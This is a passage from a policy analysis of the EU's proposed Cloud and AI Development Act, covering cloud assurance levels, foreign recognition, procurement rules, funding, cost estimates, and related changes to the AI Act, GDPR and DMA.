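| It cannot make a provider interrupt a service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept | Not met |
| It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology | Doubtful, because of export controls |
| Its market is open to EU cloud services | Largely met |
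| It gives EU cloud providers equivalent access to public contracts | Arguable, because of federal security rules |

Virkkunen called level 3 "very difficult" for American companies because of the CLOUD Act. The US could dispute that the CLOUD Act is an obstacle, though, because the Data Act allows some foreign orders for non-personal data without an international agreement if the foreign legal system requires specific reasons for an order and lets a court review objections. American warrants meet at least some of these requirements.

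The condition on sanctions looks harder to meet. American companies must by law stop serving people and organisations on US sanctions lists, such as the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. Encryption or a European subsidiary's promises could not remove that obligation. The US would have to exempt cloud services from its sanctions or sanction only targets that Europe accepts.

Export controls could also count against the US. In January 2025 it announced limits on sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland, but withdrew them in May, before they took effect.

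Peters, writing for CCIA, calls Article 18 "an impossible standard" that no major technology-producing country meets, including the EU itself. He has a point, because the EU's own rules on electronic evidence let its authorities demand data from providers wherever they store it, and most American allies have sanctions laws too. A strict reading might therefore exclude even the UK and Japan. But the comparison with the EU is a weaker objection to the rule, because a German ministry can challenge a German court order and help change German law, and it can do neither in the US.

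The Commission would have some freedom to decide how strictly to apply the conditions, although a committee of national officials could block its decision. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the UK before publishing the draft, so these countries may be the most likely to gain recognition. The US could still ask for recognition as part of a trade deal. Warso and Irion want the Commission to consult the public before deciding and to publish its assessment of each condition, which would make it harder to hide a concession to the US.

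European ownership does not fully protect data either. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French provider OVHcloud to give Canadian police account data linked to servers in France, the UK and Australia. OVHcloud argued that French law forbade it from handing over the data except through official channels between governments. In September 2025 the court upheld the order, partly because the company does business in Canada.

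OVHcloud would pass CADA's ownership test. From level 2 upwards, a provider with foreign subsidiaries would also have to separate them effectively from its European parent. That would help if a foreign court gave orders to the subsidiary, but the Ontario court addressed the French parent directly. A provider with no business outside Europe would be safer from such orders but would find it harder to grow.

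### Which level a public body would need

Member states and EU institutions would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of CADA's entry into force, and repeat it every two years. They would first identify public activities that use the cloud and help preserve public order. These activities could only be in sectors covered by the EU's main cybersecurity directive, such as energy, transport and health, or in fields such as defence, justice, border control and law enforcement.

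For each of these activities, the government would choose level 2, 3 or 4. It would have to consider how sensitive the data was, what could happen if a foreign government obtained it, and what effects an interruption would have. All other public activities would need level 1. The Commission would set the method for choosing a level and could impose a different one if it found a government's choice inadequate.

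A town library that wants to move its catalogue, lending records and staff email to the cloud would probably need level 1, because a library is unlikely to fall within the listed areas. It could choose a small Dutch provider from the Commission's public register, or Microsoft if Microsoft had obtained recognition. Lending records can reveal a reader's religion or worries about an illness, but CADA would not require anyone to weigh that, because the library's assessment would end before the stage that considers sensitivity.

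The library might not be able to ask for more protection. Warso and Irion fear that the levels would be treated as maximums, and they want the law to allow higher levels outside public order activities. Without such a rule, a provider at level 1 could complain if the library's tender demanded level 2.

A national police force might keep fingerprints, criminal records and notes on current investigations in one database. Law enforcement is on the list, so the government would have to choose one of the three higher levels. It would probably choose level 3 or 4, because a foreign government that read the files could identify informants, and an outage could leave officers unable to check a name at the border. At level 3, Amazon could not bid unless the Commission had recognised the US, but a European company using Google's software perhaps could. At level 4, that company would also have to control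 the software's development.

If the database already ran on an unsuitable service, the police would have at most 12 months to move it. That is very little time if they had to hold a tender and rewrite software that depended on one provider's tools. When buying a service, a public body could depart from the required level in three exceptional cases:

1. No recognised service can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists.
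2. The body ran a similar tender within the past year and received no suitable bids.
3. Compliance would mean buying at disproportionate cost.

The draft does not define disproportionate cost, so a reluctant buyer could try to interpret this exception broadly. But all three exceptions apply to purchases, and the separate duty to migrate within 12 months has none. The police might therefore be free to buy a cheaper unrecognised service but still have to leave the one they already use.

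Article 30 would require the library to "use" a level 1 service, apparently from the day CADA applied, with no transition period. But member states would have until that same day to appoint the authorities that recognise larger providers. At first, the register might contain little besides small companies' services, and thousands of public bodies would have to rely on the first exception. Lawmakers could solve this by making the purchasing rules apply a year later than the rest of CADA.

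### A possible extension to private companies

Article 31 would allow private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, to carry out similar assessments. In special circumstances, after consulting the member states, the Commission could require these companies, again by delegated act, to make an assessment and take particular measures against the risks.

CCIA objects that this could force companies to leave providers they trust, and demands full legislative scrutiny for any extension. Its legal argument is strong, because the EU treaties let the Commission use delegated acts only for non-essential parts of a law, and requiring thousands of private companies to change their cloud provider would be hard to describe as non-essential. A narrower measure, such as requiring electricity companies to have a backup in case their cloud provider withdrew, would be easier to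 defend.

Many companies might follow the levels voluntarily. The Commission expects regulated industries to copy public buyers' requirements, and a bank would find it convenient to choose from a register of audited services.

### Trade rules

The EU and the US both belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For the larger contracts it covers, members may not treat each other's suppliers worse than their own. They also may not disadvantage a locally established supplier because it has a foreign owner, which level 3 would do.

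The Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order, which is why "public order" appears so often in Title IV. The exception does not allow arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The EU would have a good case for a police database, and for defence it could also use a separate security exception. Its case would be weaker if governments assigned high levels to routine work. The Commission's market share target could also count against the EU, both here and in its own courts.

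The US could also argue that if the safeguards at level 2 prevent foreign access and interruption, the EU has no need to exclude foreign owners at level 3. The EU would have to reply that safeguards reduce these risks but cannot remove them, which is believable but would mean admitting that level 2 services are still exposed to some risk.

The Commission also defends the level 1 requirement on public order grounds, which is stranger because level 1 would apply to the activities that governments had not identified as helping to preserve public order. The Commission argues that the whole public sector needs basic protection against foreign access and disruption. An American start-up without a European office could challenge the requirement, although many small contracts would fall below the agreement's thresholds. The hyperscalers would have little reason to complain about level 1 because they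 already have European subsidiaries.

A formal WTO dispute might not settle much, because the losing side can block a ruling by appealing to a body that has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The US might prefer to threaten tariffs anyway.

### A closed market or the status quo

CCIA and Open Future have both called for major changes to the draft, for opposite reasons. CCIA considers levels 3 and 4 closed to foreign companies and expects each of the 27 governments to discriminate in its own way. It proposes replacing tests of origin with technical security criteria that anyone can verify.

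The common method and the Commission's power to correct national choices would limit the differences between countries, but would probably not remove them. The proposal for technical criteria is sensible for many services, and level 2 largely follows it. But technical criteria do not fully address the concern about ownership, because even if a test shows that a service is secure, the owner's government could later order the company to stop updating it.

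Warso and Irion think the draft would more likely "preserve the status quo" than help Europe build its own open-source cloud. They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1, and point out that level 2 would still allow "sovereign" services involving American hyperscalers. In their view, the Commission presents dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem, so a ministry could meet every requirement and remain just as dependent on one company.

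Warso and Irion also find gaps in how the draft protects data. From level 2 upwards, providers could not let foreign companies train AI on data generated by using the service. But the ban does not explicitly cover all the data a customer stores in the service, and it does not explicitly stop a provider from training its own AI on customers' data within the EU. Warso and Irion would require the public body's explicit permission for any such training. They would also make using several cloud providers the default, whereas the draft only tells governments to consider it.

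Some of these changes would be easy to make. Their main recommendation, to drop public order as the threshold for higher levels, would be riskier because the EU would lose its best defence under trade law. Their alternative, to define public order broadly, would keep that defence but stretch its scope. The Commission can also reply that most public services do not need the highest protection and should not have to pay for it.

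The European security industry takes a position closer to the Commission's. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) strongly supports the draft's aims but proposes amendments to protect the integrity of the levels and to get more buyers to use them. Eurosmart also wants more legal certainty and better opportunities for small companies.

### The €115 billion estimate

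On 13 October 2026, as digital ministers met in Ireland, CCIA released a study it had commissioned, which estimated that the cloud rules would cost €115 billion over ten years. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, notes that this is six times the Commission's estimate. Rudra (2026), in *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence*, gives the Commission's figure as €18 billion and stresses that Amazon, Google and Meta funded the study through CCIA.

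The total cost depends heavily on who would have to switch. According to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026), the costs arise as "governments and companies" move their systems and rewrite software. But CADA would require only public bodies to buy recognised services. It would lead to costs for companies only if the Commission used Article 31 against them, or if they chose to copy the public sector. Companies that switched by choice would presumably expect some benefit.

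An average of €11.5 billion a year seems very high for public bodies alone, since it would be nearly a fifth of the whole European cloud market in 2024, including private customers. The hyperscalers could probably reach level 1 with services much like those they sell now, so most public activities would not have to move. Buyers could also invoke disproportionate cost in some of the most expensive cases.

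The Commission's estimate may be too low, however. Agence Europe reports that the Commission expects moving systems to cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030, so the €18 billion presumably includes other costs or a longer period. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had good reason to question the cost of changing providers. Moving a virtual machine is fairly simple, but an application built around Amazon's own databases may need months of rewriting.

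The biggest unknown is how many activities governments would place at levels 3 and 4. Costs could far exceed the Commission's estimate if governments used these levels widely, but would be modest if they mostly chose level 2, which would let many public bodies keep their American providers. CCIA's figure of €115 billion and Open Future's prediction that the status quo would continue therefore cannot both be right.

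### What the final text may change

Many MEPs want the law to do more than preserve the status quo. They hoped their November report would help reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *Les eurodéputés veulent réduire la dépendance au cloud non européen* (2026). The draft leaves American companies the most room to compete at level 2 and through the Commission's power to recognise foreign countries, so amendments to these two parts would most affect who wins contracts.

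LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026), published on 27 November, suggests that the law could move the other way. The French IT news site describes American providers as adapting to European demands while trying to influence the law. It finds that the draft clearly favours their European competitors, even though the Americans now offer customers more local control. It warns, however, that the Europeans' advantage may disappear from the final text.

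That could happen without any major change to Title IV. If the Council insisted on easier conditions for foreign countries, or on a method that assigned most sensitive activities to level 2, the four levels would remain, but American companies could compete for nearly all the work.

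## Public money and purchasing power

The assurance levels would determine which providers may compete for a public contract. They would not provide money for European providers to improve their services, or favour them over American providers at the same level. For those aims, CADA relies on research programmes and many further rules on how public bodies buy, share and choose technology, with almost no new money.

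### What the Commission has budgeted

The only sums attached to CADA are in the financial statement the European Commission published with the draft. They are provisional and cover 2028 to 2034, the period of the EU's next long-term budget.

| Purpose | Amount, 2028–2034 | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Commission staff | €25.2 million | EU budget |
| Other set-up and running costs | €9.3 million | EU budget |
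| Common purchasing scheme | €33.4 million | Public bodies that use it |
| Sharing of public servers (EuroCloud) | €20.9 million | Its members |

The EU budget would contribute about €5 million a year for administration, which the Commission would take from programmes in the next budget instead of asking for more money. The Act would require 25 full-time posts, and existing Commission staff would fill 15 of them. Their tasks would include managing research projects, advising governments on acceleration zones, running the purchasing scheme and checking samples of the recognised cloud services.

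Amazon invested over $100 billion in 2025, mostly in its cloud business, according to julsimon. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CADA's seven-year contribution from the EU budget in about three and a half hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because other EU programmes could provide larger sums, but other laws, not CADA, determine those amounts.

### Eight objectives without a budget

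Most of that other money would go through the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives, which have eight objectives:

1. data centres that use less energy and water
2. European software and servers for the cloud
3. frontier AI
4. AI for robots, drones and vehicles
5. AI for industry
6. platforms for running large numbers of AI agents
7. AI in public services
8. wider use of AI in the regions, and of European cloud providers

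Some of these are very broad. The first includes small nuclear reactors, hydrogen and quantum computing. The Commission would pursue all eight through the "grand challenges" in an annex, which it could later amend by delegated act.

The main existing programmes that might fund the initiatives are Horizon Europe, which funds research, and the Digital Europe Programme, which helps put digital technology into use. Both end in 2027. Their successors could continue the support if lawmakers adopt them, but CADA would not entitle any project to a grant.

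The Commission also plans to build on existing projects such as Simpl, software for sharing data across Europe. Every member state would have to set up "Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI" to help local companies and public bodies adopt AI, but these would grow out of an existing network of digital innovation hubs. The centres would put organisations in touch with European cloud and AI providers, which could help small providers that cannot afford a large sales team. Continuing good projects is sensible, but the initiatives do not yet come with money that is both new and committed, so they are weak evidence that the EU has begun to build.

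In a post written before the Commission published the draft, julsimon argued that the Commission should concentrate funding on a few areas where Europe could stand out, but predicted that it would spread the money thinly. The draft's eight objectives make that likely. The post also points to the EU's first Chips Act, which had a comparable research programme. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU would miss the act's target of a 20% share of the world chip market, and called for "an urgent reality check".

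### The Competitiveness Fund and national aid

The Commission wants the EU's next research programme to pay for early research from 2028, and a new European Competitiveness Fund to pay for putting the results to use. In July 2025 it proposed roughly €50 billion over seven years for the fund's "Digital Leadership" section, though the final amount depends on negotiations over the whole EU budget. That money would also have to cover chips, networks and much else. Even if all of it went to the cloud, it would come to about €7 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Amazon invested worldwide in 2025.

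Public money can be useful even when it is smaller than private investment, because it can pay for research that no company would fund alone or make a bank willing to lend to a project it considers slightly too risky. The fund would have a "competitiveness seal", a quality label meant to help good projects find other backers. According to CADA's recitals, strategic data centre projects should receive the seal if they meet the fund's own conditions. A company would therefore have to obtain strategic status and then qualify for the seal, and it would still have to find funding.

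Member states could also support strategic projects, but the EU treaties generally forbid state aid that distorts competition unless the Commission approves it. CADA would not change this. If Spain wanted to give a data centre €80 million, it would normally have to notify the Commission and show that the project needed the money. Under the recitals, strategic projects should also address a market failure without crowding out private finance. This would be hard to show for a data centre with Microsoft as its main tenant, because private investors would probably fund it anyway. It would be easier to show for a European cloud company without a large customer, but that company would also be more likely to fail and lose the money.

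Another drawback of relying on national aid is that Germany and France can afford much more of it than Portugal or Latvia. EU regional funds could help poorer areas pay for digital infrastructure, but CADA does not reserve any of that money for data centres. Connect Europe asks for investment support that is "sustained and accessible", but funding that depends on a new budget every seven years, several EU programmes and 27 national treasuries is unlikely to meet that standard.

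### Points for a European contribution

Public purchasing could help European companies without giving them grants. Article 32 would require public bodies that buy "innovative" cloud services or AI systems to give bidders some credit for contributing to Europe's cloud and AI industry. Maltese buyers, for example, could no longer choose such systems on low cost alone, according to the Malta Business Bureau's *CADA Brief* (2026).

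Buyers would apply these Union added value criteria to four questions:

- Does the bidder strengthen the EU's digital supply chain, for instance by using European software or hardware?
- Does it use technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research?
- Does the innovation behind the service make Europe's supply more secure?
- Does the service run on hardware designed or made in the EU, as far as the market allows?

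An American company could earn points too, for example by running its service on European servers. If suitable European hardware did not exist, buyers could give credit for foreign hardware that makes Europe's supply more secure. The criteria would have to relate to the contract, so a bidder probably could not earn points for an unrelated research centre in Munich.

Article 32 also requires the criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. It is hard to see how a buyer could use the criteria and be sure that they would not decide the award.

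Suppose a health ministry is buying an AI system that sorts X-ray images by urgency. Bidder A relies almost entirely on American technology, while bidder B uses software from an EU-funded project. The ministry awards up to 105 points for price and quality and up to 15 for Union added value.

| | Price and quality | Union added value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 82 | 1 | 83 |
| Bidder B | 76 | 5 | 81 |
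| Bidder B with a better offer | 79 | 5 | 84 |

The criteria gain B four points on A. B still loses by two points with its first offer, but wins by one with the better offer. In the second case, A would have won by three points on price and quality alone, so the criteria were decisive in the ordinary sense of the word.

The ministry could reply that B won mainly on its 79 other points and that the criteria only tipped a close contest. But A could argue in court that "not decisive" should be read literally. If A were right, the criteria could never change who wins, and there would be no reason to score them. A court would probably look for a reading that gave them some effect, such as a limit on their weight. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that even a small weight can decide an award, because a buyer cannot know beforehand how far apart the bids will be.

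Cautious buyers may give the criteria a weight of only one or two points to avoid lawsuits. Lawmakers could prevent this by deleting "not decisive" and moving the 15-point limit from the recitals into Article 32.

The criteria could also make a purchase much more expensive. Suppose that price counts for 40 of the 105 points, that the cheapest bid gets all 40, and that a bid twice as expensive gets half. If the cheapest bid is €10 million, a bid of €11.1 million gets 36 points. B's four-point advantage would therefore offset a price about 11% higher. An advantage of the full 15 points would offset a price 60% higher, though a gap that large would be rare. The ministry would pay the difference from its own budget, so the EU could support European suppliers without spending EU money.

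The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would let buyers set aside its "Buy European" rules when following them would add disproportionate costs. Eubelius notes that the proposal presumes extra costs above 25% to be disproportionate. Article 32 of the Cloud and AI Development Act has no cost exception, so a buyer's main protection against overpaying would be the weight given to the criteria.

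The draft does not define "innovative". A ministry wanting to avoid the criteria could describe its purchase as a standard product, and most email and file storage probably is one. The criteria would apply to innovative services whatever the contract was worth, so even a town spending €10,000 on a chatbot might have to ask bidders where their chips came from. The draft does little to answer the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's question about how buyers would use such criteria.

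### A quarter for small companies

Under Article 33, member states would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies. They would include a plan for this in their national strategies and report the results every year, but would face no penalty for missing the goal.

The goal is vague enough to be easy to meet on paper. Article 33 does not make clear whether the 25% refers to the number of contracts or their value. If it refers to the number, a government that signed 100 contracts could meet the goal by giving 30 to small companies, and still spend 97% of the money with large ones. The article covers all cloud and AI purchases, whereas the recitals mention only innovation procedures, a much smaller group. Article 33 also does not require the companies to be European or to use their own technology, so a small firm that resold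 Microsoft's cloud might count if it was innovative in some other way.

Even a strict version of the goal would do little for the companies best placed to challenge the hyperscalers. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, which excludes OVHcloud and IONOS. A start-up that grew past the limit would stop counting towards the goal just as it became able to handle larger contracts.

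Some companies want the EU to go further. In January, the French cloud provider Clever Cloud (2026) called for a Small Business Act and a "Buy European Tech Act" in the EU's general procurement rules, which the Commission is revising separately. Eurosmart proposes five amendments to CADA to strengthen smaller companies' role in cloud and AI purchasing. Simpler tenders might help most, since a company with 20 employees can rarely spare two people for weeks to prepare a bid. Under Article 33, governments should use their yearly data to find such barriers and divide large contracts into smaller lots where appropriate.

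### Buying together

Many public bodies lack the money or expertise to negotiate well with a large cloud company. Under Articles 37 to 40, the Commission could buy cloud services, data centre services, software and AI systems for them.

The Commission would first sign an agreement with at least two member states. The Commission and the participating governments would form a steering committee to approve the general direction of each purchase, and the Commission would run the tender and choose the winners. A city could then order from the resulting contract without holding its own tender, even if its national government had not signed the agreement. The Commission could also buy services wholesale and resell them.

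Users of the scheme would pay a fee to cover its costs. The European Commission expects to need about €6 million a year and thinks a fee of 2% on purchases would raise it, which implies purchases of €300 million a year. Its yearly forecasts imply purchases of about €150 million in 2029 and €350 million in 2034. The Commission would lower the rate if buyers spent more than expected, and would not set up the scheme if too few joined.

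The €300 million that the Commission would spend each year is only about 0.5% of the European cloud market in 2024, but it could matter a great deal to a single supplier. It is several times the annual value of the CIA's 2013 contract with Amazon, which was worth $600 million over ten years. To have a similar effect, the Commission would have to give a large part of the business to one or two European companies. It would more likely divide the money among many suppliers and kinds of product, and American companies could compete for contracts that required only the lower assurance levels. Eurosmart has proposed an amendment to protect the sovereignty aims of common purchasing.

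Large joint contracts also tend to suit large suppliers, which works against the 25% goal for small ones. The Commission could divide each contract into lots, but it would then lose some of the bargaining power that joint buying is meant to provide. Eubelius finds the Commission's role "rather unique" in EU procurement law and wonders whether it can write specifications that suit very different projects. A small country such as Malta would probably gain more from the scheme than Germany, which already has experienced buyers with large budgets.

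### Sharing public servers

The EuroCloud Federation would let public bodies use each other's spare computing capacity. For example, two countries' tax authorities might each need extra servers when tax returns are due. If their deadlines fell in different months, they could lend each other servers instead of each paying for machines that stood idle most of the year.

Members could share servers without a public tender under three conditions. Only public bodies could take part. The lender would have to own the hardware, either directly or through a company it controls that has no private shareholders, and it could charge only for the extra costs of sharing.

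The Commission expects a membership fee of around €75,000 a year from 2029, falling to about €30,000 as more bodies join. Its revenue forecasts imply roughly 40 members in the first paying year and fewer than 100 in the long run. National ministries and large agencies could afford the fee, but most towns could not.

EuroCloud could reduce dependence on American companies without creating much of a European cloud industry. The Commission expects members to buy less from outside suppliers, and some of those suppliers would be European. A ministry that borrowed its neighbour's servers instead of renting from OVHcloud would be no more exposed to foreign control, but OVHcloud would lose a customer.

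### Open source

Open-source software makes it easier to leave a supplier, because another company can take over the same code. Article 41 has "open source first" in its title, but it only requires the EU and member states to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and components in their cloud and AI systems. It also allows security, total cost and other objective reasons to be taken into account, so a ministry could usually justify a proprietary product.

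The Commission considered a stronger measure that, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's review, would have required public buyers to assess whether open-source software was as good as the proprietary alternatives. The draft's recitals still mention an obligation to carry out an "open-source assessment", but no article contains one. The drafters seem to have removed the obligation and forgotten to delete the reference to it.

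Public bodies also would not have to publish their own software. Those that did would have to list it in a catalogue connected to a central EU one, so a town could reuse another town's parking permit system instead of paying for a new one. A network of open-source offices would meet at least twice a year to exchange experience. Someone would have to fix bugs and security holes in the shared software for years, but CADA provides no dedicated money for that. The Leadership Initiatives would support foundations that maintain such software, if the Initiatives themselves received funding.

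### What earlier projects got wrong

In the financial statement, the European Commission lists lessons from past experience, nearly all of them about regulation. It concludes, for example, that data protection rules led to "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes" in Europe's dependence on foreign providers. It does not discuss the earlier attempts to build a European cloud.

In 2012 France backed two new cloud companies with €150 million. The telecoms company Orange and the defence company Thales were behind Cloudwatt, and the telecoms company SFR and the computer maker Bull were behind Numergy. Julsimon recounts that both failed within five years because they could not attract enough customers or match the hyperscalers' scale. The French government had also divided a modest sum between two competitors with much the same purpose.

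Gaia-X, an association France and Germany launched in 2020, instead wrote common standards to connect existing cloud services, so it had no single investment budget comparable to the French one. Its supporters called it the "Airbus of the cloud", but it admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. The French provider Scaleway, a founding member, left, and the head of Nextcloud called the project a "paper monster", according to julsimon. European providers did not regain market share in the following years.

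A third attempt had much more public money. In 2023 seven member states committed €1.2 billion to a joint project on cloud and edge computing, under state aid rules for "important projects of common European interest". By early 2026, julsimon counted one working platform, virt8ra. That is a poor return so far, although research projects of this size often take many years.

CADA would best address the lack of customers. Cloudwatt and Numergy had capital but could not count on public contracts, whereas CADA would require public bodies to buy recognised services. It would also define in law what a provider must do to count as sovereign. Gaia-X left such questions to an association whose members included the companies Europe wanted to depend on less.

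CADA offers much less on scale. In julsimon's view, European providers lack the databases, AI tools and other ready-made services that keep customers with a hyperscaler, and building more data centres would not supply them. The second objective of the Leadership Initiatives directly addresses this gap but has no budget. In the same post, julsimon suggests that the Competitiveness Fund should give two or three European providers enough capital to build such services. CADA has no procedure for choosing these providers, because its strategic projects are individual data centres.

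National interests may be the hardest problem. Antonio Calcara, a professor in Brussels whom julsimon cites, argues that "failure at the EU level is designed to lead to national success", because governments use European projects to get better terms from American companies. France has Bleu, through which Orange and Capgemini offer Microsoft's cloud, and Germany has Delos, a similar venture by SAP. CADA could recognise services like these at some assurance levels, which would let both governments support a common European arrangement without giving up their own.

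## What the EU goes on regulating

CADA would create dozens of duties, and among the older laws only the AI Act has become noticeably lighter so far. In June, techUK overstated the shift away from regulation when it described the EU as building ecosystems "rather than" regulating individual technologies.

### Who would have to do what

In EU law, "shall" normally creates a duty, "may" leaves the choice to whoever holds the power, and "endeavour" requires an effort but not a result. The table applies these distinctions to the main articles of the European Commission's draft.

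| | Binding | Optional or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on member states | Adopt a cloud and AI strategy (Art. 7), designate acceleration zones (10), appoint authorities for the cloud rules (25), decide which public activities need higher assurance levels (29) | Aim to award 25% of purchases to innovative small companies (33), encourage open source (41) |
| Duties on cloud providers | Once they seek recognition: prove that they meet the criteria (19, 20) and report important changes (23) | Apply for recognition (17) |
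| Duties on public buyers | Use recognised services (30), score Union added value (32) | Join EuroCloud (34) or the common purchasing scheme (37) |
| Money | None | EU programmes "may" fund the Leadership Initiatives (6) |
| Compute | Match member states' computing time for frontier AI priority projects, if capacity is available (9) | Recognise such projects (8), "endeavour" to supply other AI projects (9) |
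| Faster permits | 12-month limit and a right to assistance in acceleration zones (12, 13) | Select strategic projects (14) |

Most of the duties are binding and most of the support is optional. The main exception is the permit limit, a form of support that would bind public authorities. The duty to match computing time is weaker because it would apply only after the Commission chose to recognise a project. *CADA*, by the law firm NautaDutilh, describes the draft as giving the EU and its member states legal instruments to commit to actions. This fits the table, in which governments would have more of the duties than companies.

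Cloud companies would not have to seek recognition, and those that sold only to private customers could ignore the levels unless the Commission extended the rules to those customers. But national authorities would have familiar powers over a provider that wanted public contracts. They could demand information, inspect its offices, order it to stop an infringement and fine it. Customers could also claim compensation for losses.

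Each member state would set its own fines, with no common maximum like the GDPR's 4% of worldwide turnover. Only the country of a provider's main establishment could enforce the rules against it, which for the hyperscalers probably means Ireland or Luxembourg. A government that wanted to keep these companies would have a reason to set its fines low.

The draft would also let the Commission expand the rules after adoption through delegated acts under five provisions. These powers would last indefinitely unless the Parliament or the Council revoked them, but the Commission could not use them to add funding. Four concern the cloud rules: the criteria for the levels, the evidence for them, the conduct of audits, and the possible extension to private companies. The fifth would let the Commission update the list of grand challenges for research.

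The Commission says in the accompanying memorandum that the draft "avoids excessive regulation". Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion subtitled their report on the cloud rules "Extensive Regulation for Limited Sovereignty Gains?", although they want some of the rules to be stricter. For example, they would turn the duty to encourage open source into a real "open source first" rule.

### The AI Act after the omnibus

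On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to several digital laws. Euronews described it that day as a plan to simplify EU digital regulation and give organisations more time to comply if they use high-risk AI to analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications.

The part on the AI Act became law quickly. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the legal technology website ComplexDiscovery. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

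| AI Act rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
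| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The two new bans took effect only this month, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists them among the main changes. Although the bill was intended to lighten the AI Act, lawmakers also used it, for reasons unrelated to competitiveness, to forbid practices they considered harmful.

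The delay is still a concession to companies. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply to it. If the software unfairly rejects someone in the meantime, that person has to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions.

The omnibus also changed the substance of some rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in AI systems and expands the AI Office's enforcement role. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, lists further changes to the rules on AI literacy, the registration of high-risk systems and the overlap with product safety laws. It also lists more exemptions for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

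AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* notes that the AI Act keeps its risk-based approach. The AI Office can now fine the makers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers could postpone the high-risk rules again. Companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation would then become an argument for it.

### The GDPR is still the same

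The part of the omnibus on data protection has moved more slowly. Among other things, the Commission proposed to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data by relying on their "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require people's consent. It also proposed to give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and to require a report only when the breach was likely to put people at high risk.

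Addleshaw Goddard reported that governments were due to vote on this part on 29 June, the day they approved the AI amendments, but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the content. The Council announced its position in October. It still needs to agree on a text with the Parliament, so for now the GDPR applies as before.

Even if the changes became law, they would be an odd industrial policy, because easier access to personal data for training would help Google and OpenAI as much as Mistral, and the two US companies have far more computing power to use it with. The EU may also have reasons for simplifying its rules that have little to do with building a European AI industry. EPRS notes that the US has increased its pressure on the EU to weaken those rules.

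### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

On 18 November 2025, the day before it presented the omnibus, the Commission opened three cloud investigations under the DMA, including one into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and one into Microsoft Azure. Neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the Commission had to establish that each was nevertheless an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

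The European Commission reached that preliminary view on 25 June 2026, three weeks after the CADA proposal. Its announcement identifies AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU.

Amazon and Microsoft both objected, according to TechSpot. Amazon argued that the DMA's burden could undermine Europe's competitiveness. Microsoft thought the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google's cloud and its Gemini AI services. Microsoft's complaint is reasonable, since Google is one of the three companies that dominate the European market, but it is a better argument for investigating Google too than for exempting Microsoft.

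Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the designations were in draft by early October and that the Commission planned to adopt them in November. It is not clear whether the Commission kept to that date. The companies will have six months to comply once designated, so a November decision would give them until May 2027.

It is also uncertain how much difference the designations would make. Most of the DMA's duties were designed for app stores, search engines and social networks. A ban on ranking one's own products above a rival's means little to a customer who rents virtual machines, though rules on moving data to another provider could matter a lot. In the third investigation, the Commission therefore examines whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, and it could then propose different duties.

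The EU's existing rules could make CADA work better. CADA would give some public bodies only 12 months to leave an unsuitable provider, which would be easier if the provider could not obstruct them. The Data Act already helps, and from 12 January 2027 it will ban cloud providers from charging customers for switching. In CADA's memorandum, the Commission calls the Data Act "an enabler for the proposal", so it evidently does not see the older rules as an obstacle to building.

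Cloud companies also have to follow the EU's main cybersecurity directive and, if they serve banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, whose requirements include risk management and regular testing. The Commission has proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to cover supply-chain risks, and a new Digital Networks Act would clarify the rules for cloud companies that run their own telecoms networks. If lawmakers adopt all these proposals, a large cloud provider will have considerably more EU law to follow in 2030 than it had in 2020.

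### An AI system delivered through the cloud

CADA and the AI Act could both apply to the same purchase, such as when a regional government buys online access to an AI system that sorts job applications. Recital 10 of CADA counts on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service, but it includes only the delivery in that service and excludes the AI system and its underlying model.

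The regional government would therefore need a cloud service of at least level 1. The AI Act would govern whether the system was safe and fair enough to use on applicants. The GDPR would protect the applicants' data throughout. On the Commission's timetable, CADA would not apply until early 2029, so even the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules would start first.

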